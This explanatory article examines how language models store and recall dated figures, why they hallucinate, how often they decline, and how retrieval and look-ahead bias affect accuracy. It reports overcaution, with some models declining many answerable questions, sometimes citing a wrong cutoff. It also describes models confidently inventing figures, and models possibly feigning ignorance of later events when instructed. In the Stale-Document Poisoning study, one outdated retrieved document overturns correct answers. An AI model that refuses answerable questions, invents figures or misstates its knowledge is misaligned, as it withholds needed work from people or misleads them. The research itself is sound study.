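These experiments provide less evidence about dated figures than about names. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that could change, such as median household income with no year given, but kept those with a fixed date, such as the 50 billion rupees in bookings made through the Indian bus-ticket company redBus in 2018. So the benchmark contains some dated facts, but it doesn't test whether a model can choose the right value from a series. The redBus passage, for example, doesn't require the model to tell 2018 apart from hundreds of other dates.

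The grading was also lenient. An answer of "approximately 160 million" counted as correct for the 159.2 million iPhone 11s sold by March 2022. Calderon and colleagues checked that reverse questions remained harder within each type of answer, but published no separate results for dates or numbers.

Wikipedia is a favourable source for testing what models have stored. Developers are likely to include it in training, and Cheng and colleagues found many old copies of its articles on the web. Even the least-viewed fifth of the articles may therefore have appeared in the training data many times, in nearly the same words. The S&P 500's close on an ordinary day in 1994 mostly appears in tables of similar figures, without distinctive text around it. Storing 98 percent of these Wikipedia facts is weak evidence that a model has also stored a daily series like this one.

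#### Answers that start with the same digit

Sok and colleagues broke down one result by type of answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison favoured correct starts over wrong ones in 72 percent of pairs overall. The share was highest for creative works, at 81 percent, and lowest for dates, at 64 percent. Dates made up only 7 percent of the questions. If they made up the same share of the pairs, the result for dates rests on about 60 pairs and could be off by 12 points either way. These questions also ask for a date as the answer, such as when something happened, so they don't test whether a date can select a figure. There is no separate result for numbers, which made up 4 percent of the questions.

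The method doesn't suit most series. If a model wrongly answers 4.7 for the unemployment rate in March 2017, its first token is already right, so supplying the 4 changes nothing. The same is true of the S&P 500's close on 11 July 2017, because every close that summer started with a 2. In about 7 percent of the errors Sok and colleagues studied, the model's first token was already correct, and supplying it fixed only 5.5 percent of these. The method also helped less with longer answers and shorter first tokens, both of which apply to figures written digit by digit.

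A better test for a closing level would supply "2,425" and check whether the model adds ".53". A guess would be right about once in a hundred tries. Passing would show only that the model had stored the number, not that it had linked the number to the right date, so the test would also have to swap dates, as the paired questions swapped cities.

#### Repeated attempts

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on facts that resemble figures, namely the codes that two biomedical catalogues assign to medical features and gene functions. The model counts as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one of 50 sampled answers is right, even if its most probable answer is wrong.

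Whether this works for a dated figure depends on how many values are plausible. Suppose a model knows only that the unemployment rate was between 4.0 and 4.9 percent and picks at random. The chance that at least one of 50 answers is right is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

so the test would credit it with knowledge almost every time. For an index close, where the best guess is right about once in 6,000 days, 50 guesses would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Repeated sampling could therefore detect a stored closing level, but it would be nearly useless for unemployment unless the researchers also counted how often each answer appeared.

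#### The nearest direct tests

Kotawala's experiment is the closest to a direct test on a series. The model ranked the right monthly value first well before it could write that value, but the model was small and the figures were invented. GPT-4o's improvement when given earlier share prices is weaker evidence, because a model that had stored none of the prices would improve too.

A model may have stored several competing answers to a question about a dated fact, but tests of recall usually check for only one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions about obscure facts with several documented accounts. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one verified answer but often left others out. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every account for about 5 percent of questions on average, and the best model, Kimi-K3, did so for 52 percent.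 The experiment doesn't show whether the models lacked the missing accounts or had stored them and left them out. The same uncertainty applies when a model gives a first estimate of GDP growth and omits the revision.

### Different remedies

The two failures need different remedies. If a model has not stored a figure, neither rewording the question nor more reasoning will retrieve it. The developer can train a larger model or add text that states the figure more often, or the user can supply the figure with the question. If the model has stored the figure but does not produce it, more copies of the same text may be a poor use of training. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding question-and-answer pairs to pretraining, or using the later stages of training to improve how a model uses what it has stored.

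The two cases may be less distinct than this suggests. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested 230 simple facts, such as capitals and the cities where companies are based, in different formats. Facts that a model learned in one format often failed to carry over to another, and the researchers located separate parameters that held the same fact for different tasks. On this view, a model that can complete a Wikipedia passage has stored the fact in a form that works for that task, but may never have stored it in a form that works for answering questions. Training on questions would then add something missing, much as varied wordings did in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

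Reasoning is the only remedy available to an ordinary user, but it can make answers about exact figures worse, as it did when Kotawala tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on monthly returns. A model may find the name of a club by first writing about Manchester in the 1990s, but writing about the economy in 2017 probably just leads it to a plausible rate, as in the Federal Reserve study's sample answer.

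## When a model guesses instead of declining

The fourth premise is that when a model can't produce the right figure, it often gives a plausible one instead of saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

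Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to both stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that makes up some facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. Later training doesn't stop this, because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Why pretraining leads to made-up figures

The pretraining half extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that can't be worked out from the rest of the training text. An index's closing level is close to arbitrary in this sense, whereas a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 by learning the rule for comparing numbers.

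The argument also needs the idea of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and colleagues use a weaker condition. They take the set A of all answers to which the model gives more than a certain small probability, and compare how often the model would produce an answer from A with how often the training text contains one:

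δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the answers in A too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the average training penalty, so training tends to correct the total.

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 dated values, of which 200 appear once and 800 appear five times each. That makes 4,200 statements. If we remove one at random, the chance that its value is missing from the remaining text is 200 in 4,200, or 4.8 percent. A new statement is in much the same position as the removed one, so about 4.8 percent of new statements will give a value that isn't in the collection. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

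If people ask a model questions in the same proportions, about 4.8 percent of them will concern values that never appeared in its training text. The model can't work these values out. It also can't decline every time and remain calibrated, because it would produce "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in the training text. So it spreads its probability over plausible values, nearly all of which are wrong, and it errs at least about 4.8 percent of the time.

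In this argument, the model errs on values that never appear in the collection, and the 200 values that appear once serve only to estimate how many of those there are. A model could therefore memorize all 1,000 values and still err 4.8 percent of the time. The rate depends on the number of statements, not the number of values. If the collection had only 1,000 statements, and 200 of them gave values found nowhere else, the rate would be 20 percent.

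The full result has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s/N − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, N is the number of statements, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. With 4,200 statements the third term is about 1.3, which is more than any error rate can be, so the formula guarantees nothing for a collection this small. With a billion statements in the same proportions, the term shrinks to 0.005 and the floor is about 4.3 percent, less the other two corrections. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the floor.

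### What the result assumes and leaves out

The proof assumes that the training statements are independent samples, that all are true, and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, since models also repeat mistakes in their training text.

The proof also assumes that the answers to different questions are unrelated. On the rough figures used earlier, though, a model that knows February's unemployment rate can guess March's correctly 30 percent of the time. The floor is therefore too high for unemployment, but about right for closing levels. The proof also weights questions by how often the text covers them, so someone who asks about ordinary days in 1994 as readily as about the crash of October 1987 should expect more errors.

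For facts that appear several times, Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why pretraining should cause errors. Yet they note that models often invent references to published papers, even though bibliographies repeat the real ones, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Their proof gives a minimum error rate for any learner, even one that keeps everything it has read. Real models also forget facts between exposures, as Chang and colleagues found. Much of the error on dated figures that appear five or ten times must therefore come from forgetting and from confusion between neighbouring dates.

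The floor also applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, because it would decline far more often than ordinary text does. Later training can also make a model less well calibrated. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. A model can also get around the floor by looking a fact up when someone asks.

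### Testing the once-seen rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent.

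The slope of one half doesn't contradict the theory, because the models also became less calibrated as the once-seen share rose, and the formula subtracts miscalibration. But some of the errors probably occurred because models this simple can join the first half of one true fact to the second half of another.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. In one of the models, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times each near the end of training cut false statements by about 40 percent. In the two GPT-2 models, which have the same basic design as today's chatbots, repetition helped only at the start of training and cut false statements by 8 to 10 percent.

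This remedy would do little for someone asking about a particular date. Miao and Kearns measured false statements in text the models wrote freely, where a model can stick to what it has learned best. When they instead prompted a model for a specific detail, repetition left its accuracy about the same, while ordinary training kept improving it.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models to be useful and honest, and could also train them to decline when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages declining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of guessing the unemployment rate correctly would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by declining. A guess at an S&P 500 close is almost never exactly right, but guessing still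 scores slightly better on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way. The tenth uses a rating scale on which an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing errors.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

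p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the 30 percent guess at the unemployment rate would have an expected score of −6.

The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a count of tests, not by changing the grading and observing what happens to a model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to four older tests and narrows it, since a test affects a model most directly when developers use it for training. For example, in reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a response without the right number earns nothing, so the model never gets a reward for declining. This fits a result that *PhantomBench* (2026) cites from an earlier benchmark, that training models to reason makes them worse at declining questions they can't answer.

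Developers can also reward declining. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), each prompt includes a sentence indicating the reward, between 0.2 and 0.8, that the model will get for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model earns a higher average reward by declining whenever its chance of being right is below the stated reward, so the stated reward acts as a confidence target.

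#### What recent models score when they may decline

*FinCutBench* (2026) shows how much the grading matters. It asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026, three times each. One version required the models to choose an answer, and the other let them say "I don't know". The last two columns are calculated from its results, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

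| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined when allowed | Right when it chose to answer | Points per 100 questions, had to answer | Points per 100 questions, could decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | −16.6 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | −24.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | −28.8 | 2.5 |
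| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | −25.0 | 6.2 |

When GPT-6 Astra is allowed to decline, its accuracy falls from 53.8 to 3.5 percent on a measure that counts declining as wrong, although the answers it does give are almost always correct. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank this version far below the one that guesses.

With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra would score higher by answering everything, so it evidently declined many questions that it had a better than even chance of getting right. With a 3-point penalty (a confidence target of 0.75), answering everything would score about −85, while declining some questions, as it did, would score about 3. Without a stated target, a model has no information about which of these policies the person asking would prefer.

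These results also count against a strong version of the fourth premise. Current models usually choose "I don't know" on questions about recent events when it is offered as an option.

### Who declines

Models differ widely in how often they decline, even under the same instructions. Pęzik and colleagues told every model in their news test not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. For events after the last drop in a model's scores, Gemma 3 4B declined 13 percent of questions, gpt-oss-120b 32 percent, Grok 4 77 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 95 percent, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99 percent. The researchers suggest that smaller models are more likely to guess, but Ministral 8B declined 92 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 81 percent, so size isn't the main factor.

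A cautious model may decline questions that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29 percent of questions about events up to February 2023, while Grok 4 declined only about 6 percent of them and scored higher. *Know2Guess* (2026) found the same trade-off in open models. Qwen3-8B declined every question that had no supported answer, but also declined too many that did, while Llama 3 8B rarely declined anything.

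#### Invented series

Kotawala ran the clearest test on dated figures. He made up five financial series, with names such as "Brennan-Iyer mean-reversion premium factor", and asked eight models for each series' value in 12 different months. The three Claude models declined all 180 times. The five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number 295 times out of 300.

Kotawala attributes the split to the companies' policies on when a model should decline, which seems the most likely explanation. Ability doesn't explain it, since GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the OpenAI models, gave a number every time. Leaderboards don't explain it either, since all these companies compete on much the same ones.

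Despite their perfect record, the Claude models can still guess when they lack a figure. Asked about five real but less famous series from French's data library, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a number 196 times out of 200 and came within 0.25 points only about 8 percent of the time. It seems to decline when it doesn't recognise the name of a series, and to guess when it recognises the name but doesn't have the value. Most questions about dated figures are of the second kind, because people usually ask about series that exist.

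The link between declining and knowledge is even looser in Llama 3.1 8B. It declined every question about the monthly market excess return but answered all 40 about the monthly return on the S&P 500. Only one of those answers was within 0.25 points of the correct figure.

#### Recent months

The Claude models also decline more often when the date is recent. Kotawala asked Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 for the market excess return in each of the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026. Opus answered for 8 months and Sonnet for 3, though both had answered almost every question about earlier decades. Their answers were close to the actual returns, with correlations of 0.99 for Opus and 0.98 for Sonnet and average errors of 0.44 and 0.60 points, but only half of Opus's answers and one of Sonnet's three were within 0.25 points. Sonnet sometimes gave a July 2025 knowledge cutoff as its reason for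 declining, even when the question was about April 2025.

A model can learn to be cautious with questions about the period after a certain date, because the date is in the question. It is harder for a model to learn when to be cautious about a figure from an ordinary month in 1994, because nothing in the question shows whether that figure is stored in its parameters.

### Signs of confidence

A model's token probabilities give some indication of when it is guessing. When GPT-5.4 answered Kotawala's questions about the market excess return, the entropy of its first two tokens averaged 0.21 bits, meaning it was nearly certain. The average was 0.78 bits for a real series that it recalled poorly and 1.14 bits for invented series. This difference isn't visible in the answers alone, because the model gave a definite number in each case.

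Models can also express some of their uncertainty when asked. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, gave four leading models 1,300 yes-or-no questions that had been settled in 2023 and 2024 on a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. The models had to give a probability, say whether they remembered the event, and leave the outcome blank if they didn't. The share left blank ranged from 21 percent for GPT-5.5 to 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models said they recalled an outcome, they gave high confidence if they were correct and middling confidence if they were wrong.

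Models were weak on dates and figures even when their recollections were otherwise correct. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won an Emmy but dated the ceremony to 22 September instead of 15 September. The graders ignored date errors of a few days and accepted figures within about 10 percent, so the results give little evidence of how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy on exact values.

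Bhaskara and colleagues also found that a model's forecasts were worse where it had misremembered the outcomes of similar past events. This link was about three times as strong as the link between worse forecasts and outcomes the model had left blank. The comparison can't establish cause, but it is a reason to prefer a blank to a wrong figure.

### Changing the policy with a sentence

A single instruction can change whether a model declines, regardless of what it has memorized. Opus 4.7 normally answers every question about historical market returns. When Kotawala added one line to the system prompt discouraging such answers, it declined all of them, and still did so when the user insisted in any of six ways.

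## Answering time-sensitive questions with a language model

A model that declines to give a figure does less harm than one that guesses, but the person asking still needs the figure. The kind of question mainly determines whether the model's memory is reliable enough and what to use if it isn't.

| Kind of question | Example | Can memory serve? | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging and much repeated | The capital of France | Yes | Nothing |
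| Dated and much published | The US unemployment rate in March 2017 | Often, in a large model, but a wrong answer looks just like a right one | Use memory for a rough figure and the agency's table for an exact one |
| Dated and obscure | A small company's share price at the end of March 2017 | No | Look it up, or paste the data into the prompt |
| Currently changing | The province a Vietnamese address belongs to | Not reliably, because the answer may be out of date | Search, and put "as of" and today's date in the question |
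| After the cutoff | Last month's inflation rate | No | Search, or supply the figure |
| "As of" a past date | What a forecaster in December 2010 would have expected for 2011 | No, because the model has learned what happened next | Test on events after the model's cutoff, or use a model whose training text stops at that date |

It is harder to decide whether to rely on a model for dated figures that many sites publish. GPT-4o probably recalls the S&P 500's close on 11 July 2017 correctly, and anyone who needs only a rough level can use its answer. Anyone who plans to quote the figure should look it up, since that takes a minute and the answer doesn't show whether the figure is exact or slightly off.

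### Retrieval, step by step

Most of the advice in the table amounts to using retrieval, which means fetching documents after receiving a question and answering from them. Suppose someone asks an assistant with web search what the US unemployment rate was in March 2017.

1. The model, or a separate program, decides whether to search.
2. The model writes a query, such as "US unemployment rate March 2017".
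3. A search system ranks pages against the query. Some systems match words. Others turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how close their lists are to the query's.
4. A second program, a re-ranker, often compares the top results with the query more carefully and reorders them.
5. The system adds the best passages to the prompt.
6. The model writes an answer, drawing on both the passages and its own parameters.

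Newer assistants repeat steps 2 to 5, reading the results and searching again until they have enough.

Retrieval removes the main obstacle to giving a rare figure correctly, because the model needs only one page that states it. But the model still has to use the date to pick the right value, and pages about unemployment, for example, contain many similar percentages for other months.

### How much search helps

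Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models with and without web search on questions about fast-changing facts from three existing tests. FreshQA's questions are fairly general, InfoDeepSeek's need several rounds of searching, and SealQA's were each revised until leading models consistently failed them. The reported percentages imply 144 questions in all.

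| Model | Right from memory | Right with search | Right with search, FreshQA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 70% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 51% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 49% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 40% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 17% | 35% |

Search cut GPT-5.4's errors from 74 questions to 43, but Gemma 4 gained almost nothing, so adding a search tool doesn't guarantee better answers. The choice of tool also matters, at least for GPT-5.4, the strongest model, which did much worse with other companies' search tools than with its own. The overall scores understate how well these models do on everyday questions, since SealQA is hard by design and makes up almost half the set. With so few questions, each overall score could also be off by about 8 points.

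Hu and colleagues then worked out where each failure began. They first checked whether the search had returned the information needed. If it hadn't, they judged whether the query or the search engine was at fault. If it had, they gave the model only the right pages, and a wrong answer meant that it had misread them. If it answered correctly, they added back the other pages from the search, and attributed any wrong answer to those pages. The automatic version of this procedure agreed closely with human checkers.

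The most common failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was answering from a wrong page when they also had the right one.

Some answers marked wrong were correct. Hu and colleagues checked the tests' reference answers by hand and found that 76 percent of the faulty ones had become outdated.

### Where time still causes errors

#### An old page ranked first

Pages about the same subject at different times use nearly the same words. *TEMPS* (2026) notes that a high similarity score doesn't mean two sentences refer to compatible times, so a search system that ranks by similarity can easily put an outdated page first.

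Favouring newer pages, the obvious remedy, has its own problems. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports that sorting results by date could push relevant ones down, and that a small model told to prefer recent statements could still choose the wrong value. Hu and colleagues found that two earlier tests overstated how well this remedy works. Nearly all the misleading pages in those tests were older than the correct one, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest.

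A harder test uses pages that mislead in other ways. One of its questions is who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year. Before February 2024, the sound engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared the record with four each. A page from 2026 lists Taylor Swift as the *artist* with the most wins, which is newer information but answers a narrower question. An unreliable site could also republish the old tie with a 2026 date. Choosing the newest page gives a wrong answer in both cases.

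Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how much damage a single outdated document can do. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had told courts to defer to federal agencies. For each model they calculated

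P = (right without the document, wrong with it) / (right without the document)

Among questions the models could already answer correctly, the outdated document overturned 30 percent of Llama's answers and 37 percent of Qwen's. These figures rose to 66 and 75 percent when the prompt told the models to follow the document. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was also affected, and a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the document was up to date, the open models followed it in 97 to 100 percent of trials.

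A real search usually returns several pages, so this is close to a worst case. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from both before and after Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30 percent of the time. Five models that knew about it did so at most 5 percent of the time. Those five were also mostly larger, so it's unclear whether the difference came from knowledge or size.

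Labelling passages with their dates helped surprisingly little. Phan and Nguyen's small models recovered at most 4 points. Ahmed and colleagues tested the same idea by showing models 50 old recommendations twice each, once with a question date when the recommendation was still valid and once with a date after it had been replaced. The models' answers barely changed between the two dates. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. The smaller versions improved less.

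So large models can apply an expiry date but don't reliably work one out from a publication date. Few web pages include the date their contents expired, because their authors couldn't know it. The page that replaced them is more likely to give that date, which is a reason to search for changes as well as for the answer. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a re-ranker that uses each page's date and any signs that the page has been replaced. This reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate.

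#### A figure for the wrong period

A statistic has a publication date and a period it describes, and the two rarely match. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the March 2017 unemployment rate on 7 April. News stories dated March 2017 report February's rate, 4.7 percent. A search system that favours pages dated close to "March 2017" would therefore favour the wrong figure. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) describes an earlier system, TempRALM, that adds a score for closeness in time to the score for similarity:

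score = text similarity + closeness of the passage's date to the query's date

A closeness score based on publication date suits a question about an event that newspapers covered on the day. For a monthly statistic, the score should use the month the figure describes, which is usually in the text or in a table's row label.

Hu and colleagues give misread tables as one example of models failing when given only the right pages. In a table of monthly rates, reading one row too high or too low gives a believable answer. Asking the model to quote the row label along with the figure makes this kind of mistake easy to spot.

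#### A first estimate taken for a revision

A search for "GDP growth second quarter 2014" may return a news story with the first estimate, the agency's current table with the revised figure, or both. Both pages are correct, and neither is out of date in the way a superseded medical guideline is.

The question has to specify either the first estimate or a revised one, and the search has to reach a source that stores them separately. For first estimates, Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Real-Time Data Set, which stores economic figures as agencies first published them. Ordinary web pages seldom label a figure as first or revised, so the page's date is the best clue.

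#### A remembered value against the document

A model might also ignore the page and give the value it learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MemoReason*, using the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They wrote 12 questions about each, then made ten altered copies that replaced the real names, numbers and dates with invented ones but kept the logic the same.

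All nine models did worse on the altered texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent. If memory had been overriding the text, the wrong answers should have repeated the real facts, but on questions that required reasoning, only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers did.

This is reassuring, but the subjects of the altered texts had invented names, so the models had little reason to remember anything about them. A page about US unemployment has a familiar subject, and only the figure may differ from the one the model remembers. The closest match in the experiment is a set of texts with only some of the details replaced. The three models shown in most detail did worse as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Conflict between remembered and stated details about familiar subjects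 would explain that dip.

This evidence and Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that people using retrieval should worry more about an incorrect page overriding what the model correctly remembers than about the reverse. Memory is more likely to cause errors when the page lacks the answer. Tighidet and colleagues found a slight, statistically unclear sign that models are more likely to answer a question the text doesn't settle when the text is about real things. If a table stops at February 2017, a model may fill in March from memory, and the answer will look as if it came from the table.

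### Deciding when to search

Searching for every question takes time and money, and an outdated page can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval* describes several ways to decide when to search. FLARE searches when the model gives a low probability to words in the sentence it is about to write. Adaptive-RAG uses a small classifier to judge how complex the question is, then searches once, several times or not at all. The paper's own system sorts questions into current, historical and timeless.

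Searching when the model is unsure should work fairly well for historical figures because, as the previous section described, GPT-5.4 spread its probability more widely when it recalled a figure poorly than when it knew it. This approach should work badly for facts that have changed, because a model may have learned the old answer from thousands of pages and give it with high confidence.

Sorting questions by type has the opposite weakness. A question about who holds an office is easy to recognise as having an answer that changes, but the S&P 500's close on an ordinary day in 1994 will never change, so a classifier that checks only for changing answers would have the model answer from memory. Even on that simpler judgement, the best model Pletenev and colleagues tested scored only 0.87. The two methods fail on different questions, so it makes sense to search if either one flags the question.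 For any exact figure, always looking it up is probably better than using either method.

### What today's date in the prompt changes

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt. This helps with questions that require calculating from the current date, such as someone's age or which month "last month" was. It should also help the model write a good search query. Hu and colleagues list a wrong time expression in the query as one way a search can go wrong before it starts.

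Including a date in a question doesn't give the model any facts it lacks. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's close on particular days after its training cutoff, it gave a figure for 292 of 354 days, and most of the figures were far too low.

Giving a model the date also doesn't reliably bring out newer facts that it has stored. In Phan and Nguyen's test, today's date in the system prompt helped much less than a date in the question, and getting the date from a tool worked no better than the system prompt. The researchers gave six models a tool that returns the current date but didn't tell them to use it. Five never did, and GPT-6 Luna used it for 29 percent of the questions but then gave the old province every time. When the conversation already contained the date, either from the tool or from an earlier message, 69 to 99 percent of answers still gave only the old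 province. These models were answering without reasoning. When GPT-6 Luna reasoned and was told to call the tool, it mostly applied the date, but 29 percent of its answers were still out of date.

Some models receive a date that the user never sees. For example, the open model Muse-Glimmer has a template that adds its training cutoff and today's date. The model gave the new province for 55 percent of old addresses with these dates and for 9 percent without them.

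Phan and Nguyen cite another group's finding that changing only the date in the system prompt moved scores on tests unrelated to time by up to 14 points. They also cite RT-QA, a Chinese test of search agents, in which agents that had today's date in the system prompt drifted back to using past dates from the pages they retrieved. It is safest for users to put the date in the question, as in "as of December 2026", and to repeat it if the conversation goes on to other searches.

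### Questions set in the past

Researchers often want to know how well a method would have predicted events that have already happened. An economist might prompt a model to forecast GDP growth for the first quarter of 2011 as if it were December 2010, then compare the forecast with the actual figure. If the outcome was in the model's training data, the test may measure recall instead of forecasting ability. This problem is called look-ahead bias, and it can occur even when every document in the prompt is from 2010 or earlier.

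#### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, putting the instruction in the system prompt, the user's message or both. They asked for each quarter's GDP growth from 1990 to 2023 and checked whether its answers fell on the correct side of 2.5 percent.

| Where the instruction appeared | Right, 1990–2010 | Right, 2011–2023 | Quarters answered, 2011–2023 |
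|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 of 51 |

With the instruction in the system prompt, the model did as well on the years it was supposed to ignore as on earlier years, and its average error was smaller, 0.05 points against 0.11. On quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time. That figure covers only six quarters and probably means two right out of five, since 40 percent of six isn't a whole number. The comparison is still convincing, because no forecaster gets 98 percent of such calls right over 12 years.

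Repeating the instruction in the user's message mostly produced refusals. The few remaining answers were less accurate, and almost all of them were too high, by about 0.6 points on average. The answers don't show whether they are real forecasts from what was known in 2010 or imitations of a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let θ be the parameters that a model gets from training on all its text, and θₜ the ones that the same training would have produced from text up to date *t*. For a question Q, the researcher wants the answer that θₜ would give, but can observe only

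answer(Q, P; θ)

where P is an instruction such as "use only data before 2010". The instruction changes the prompt and leaves θ as it was. A correct forecast may come from skill or from memory, and a wrong one may come from real ignorance or from a pretence of it. Training a finished model to "forget" later events has the same problem, because it may only learn not to mention them.

They conclude that forecasts made under such instructions carry no information about what the model would have predicted in 2010. This follows only if we assume nothing about how the model works. In practice we can assume something, and the 98 percent result is persuasive evidence of leaked memory because forecasting skill is such an implausible explanation. The argument is most useful for intermediate accuracy. If a model told to ignore later events is right 58 percent of the time, we can't tell whether it has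 modest forecasting ability or a little leaked memory.

The bias can affect tasks that don't look like forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of judging whether a 2007 article about the housing market is optimistic. A reader in 2007 might have said yes, but a model that has learned about the 2008 crisis may rate it as negative. Picking out the company names in the same article doesn't have this problem, because the answer doesn't depend on later events.

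#### Hiding the date

Another approach is to remove names and dates so that the model can't tell which period a text comes from. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of company earnings calls from 2006 to 2023 and replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66 percent of calls by large companies overall, and in 31 percent of calls by small ones. Masking worked better on short texts. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o identified companies in the largest tenth 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for a random guess.

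Economic data can reveal the date as well. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, used GPT-6 Luna to simulate households and predict consumer confidence surveys. Given a date, the model could reproduce the University of Michigan's confidence index from memory with a typical error of 0.09 points. They therefore gave the simulated households only economic data and front-page news, with all dates and past index values removed.

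In one test, researchers gave GPT-6 Luna undated interest rates, prices and headlines from each of 147 months. It named the exact month in 81 percent of queries and came within one month for 99 percent of the months, so this material is evidently enough to identify a date.

Lin and colleagues argue from two tests that their forecasts nevertheless didn't draw on memory. The forecasts didn't share the errors in the model's remembered index values, as they should have if they relied on those values. The simulation should also have done best in the months the model remembered best, but its advantage over repeating the previous month's index came entirely from the other months. In the 80 months where the model's memory of the index was more than a point off, the simulation's typical error was 3.85 points, against 4.73 for repeating the last value. In the 67 months the model remembered well, the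 two methods were about equally accurate.

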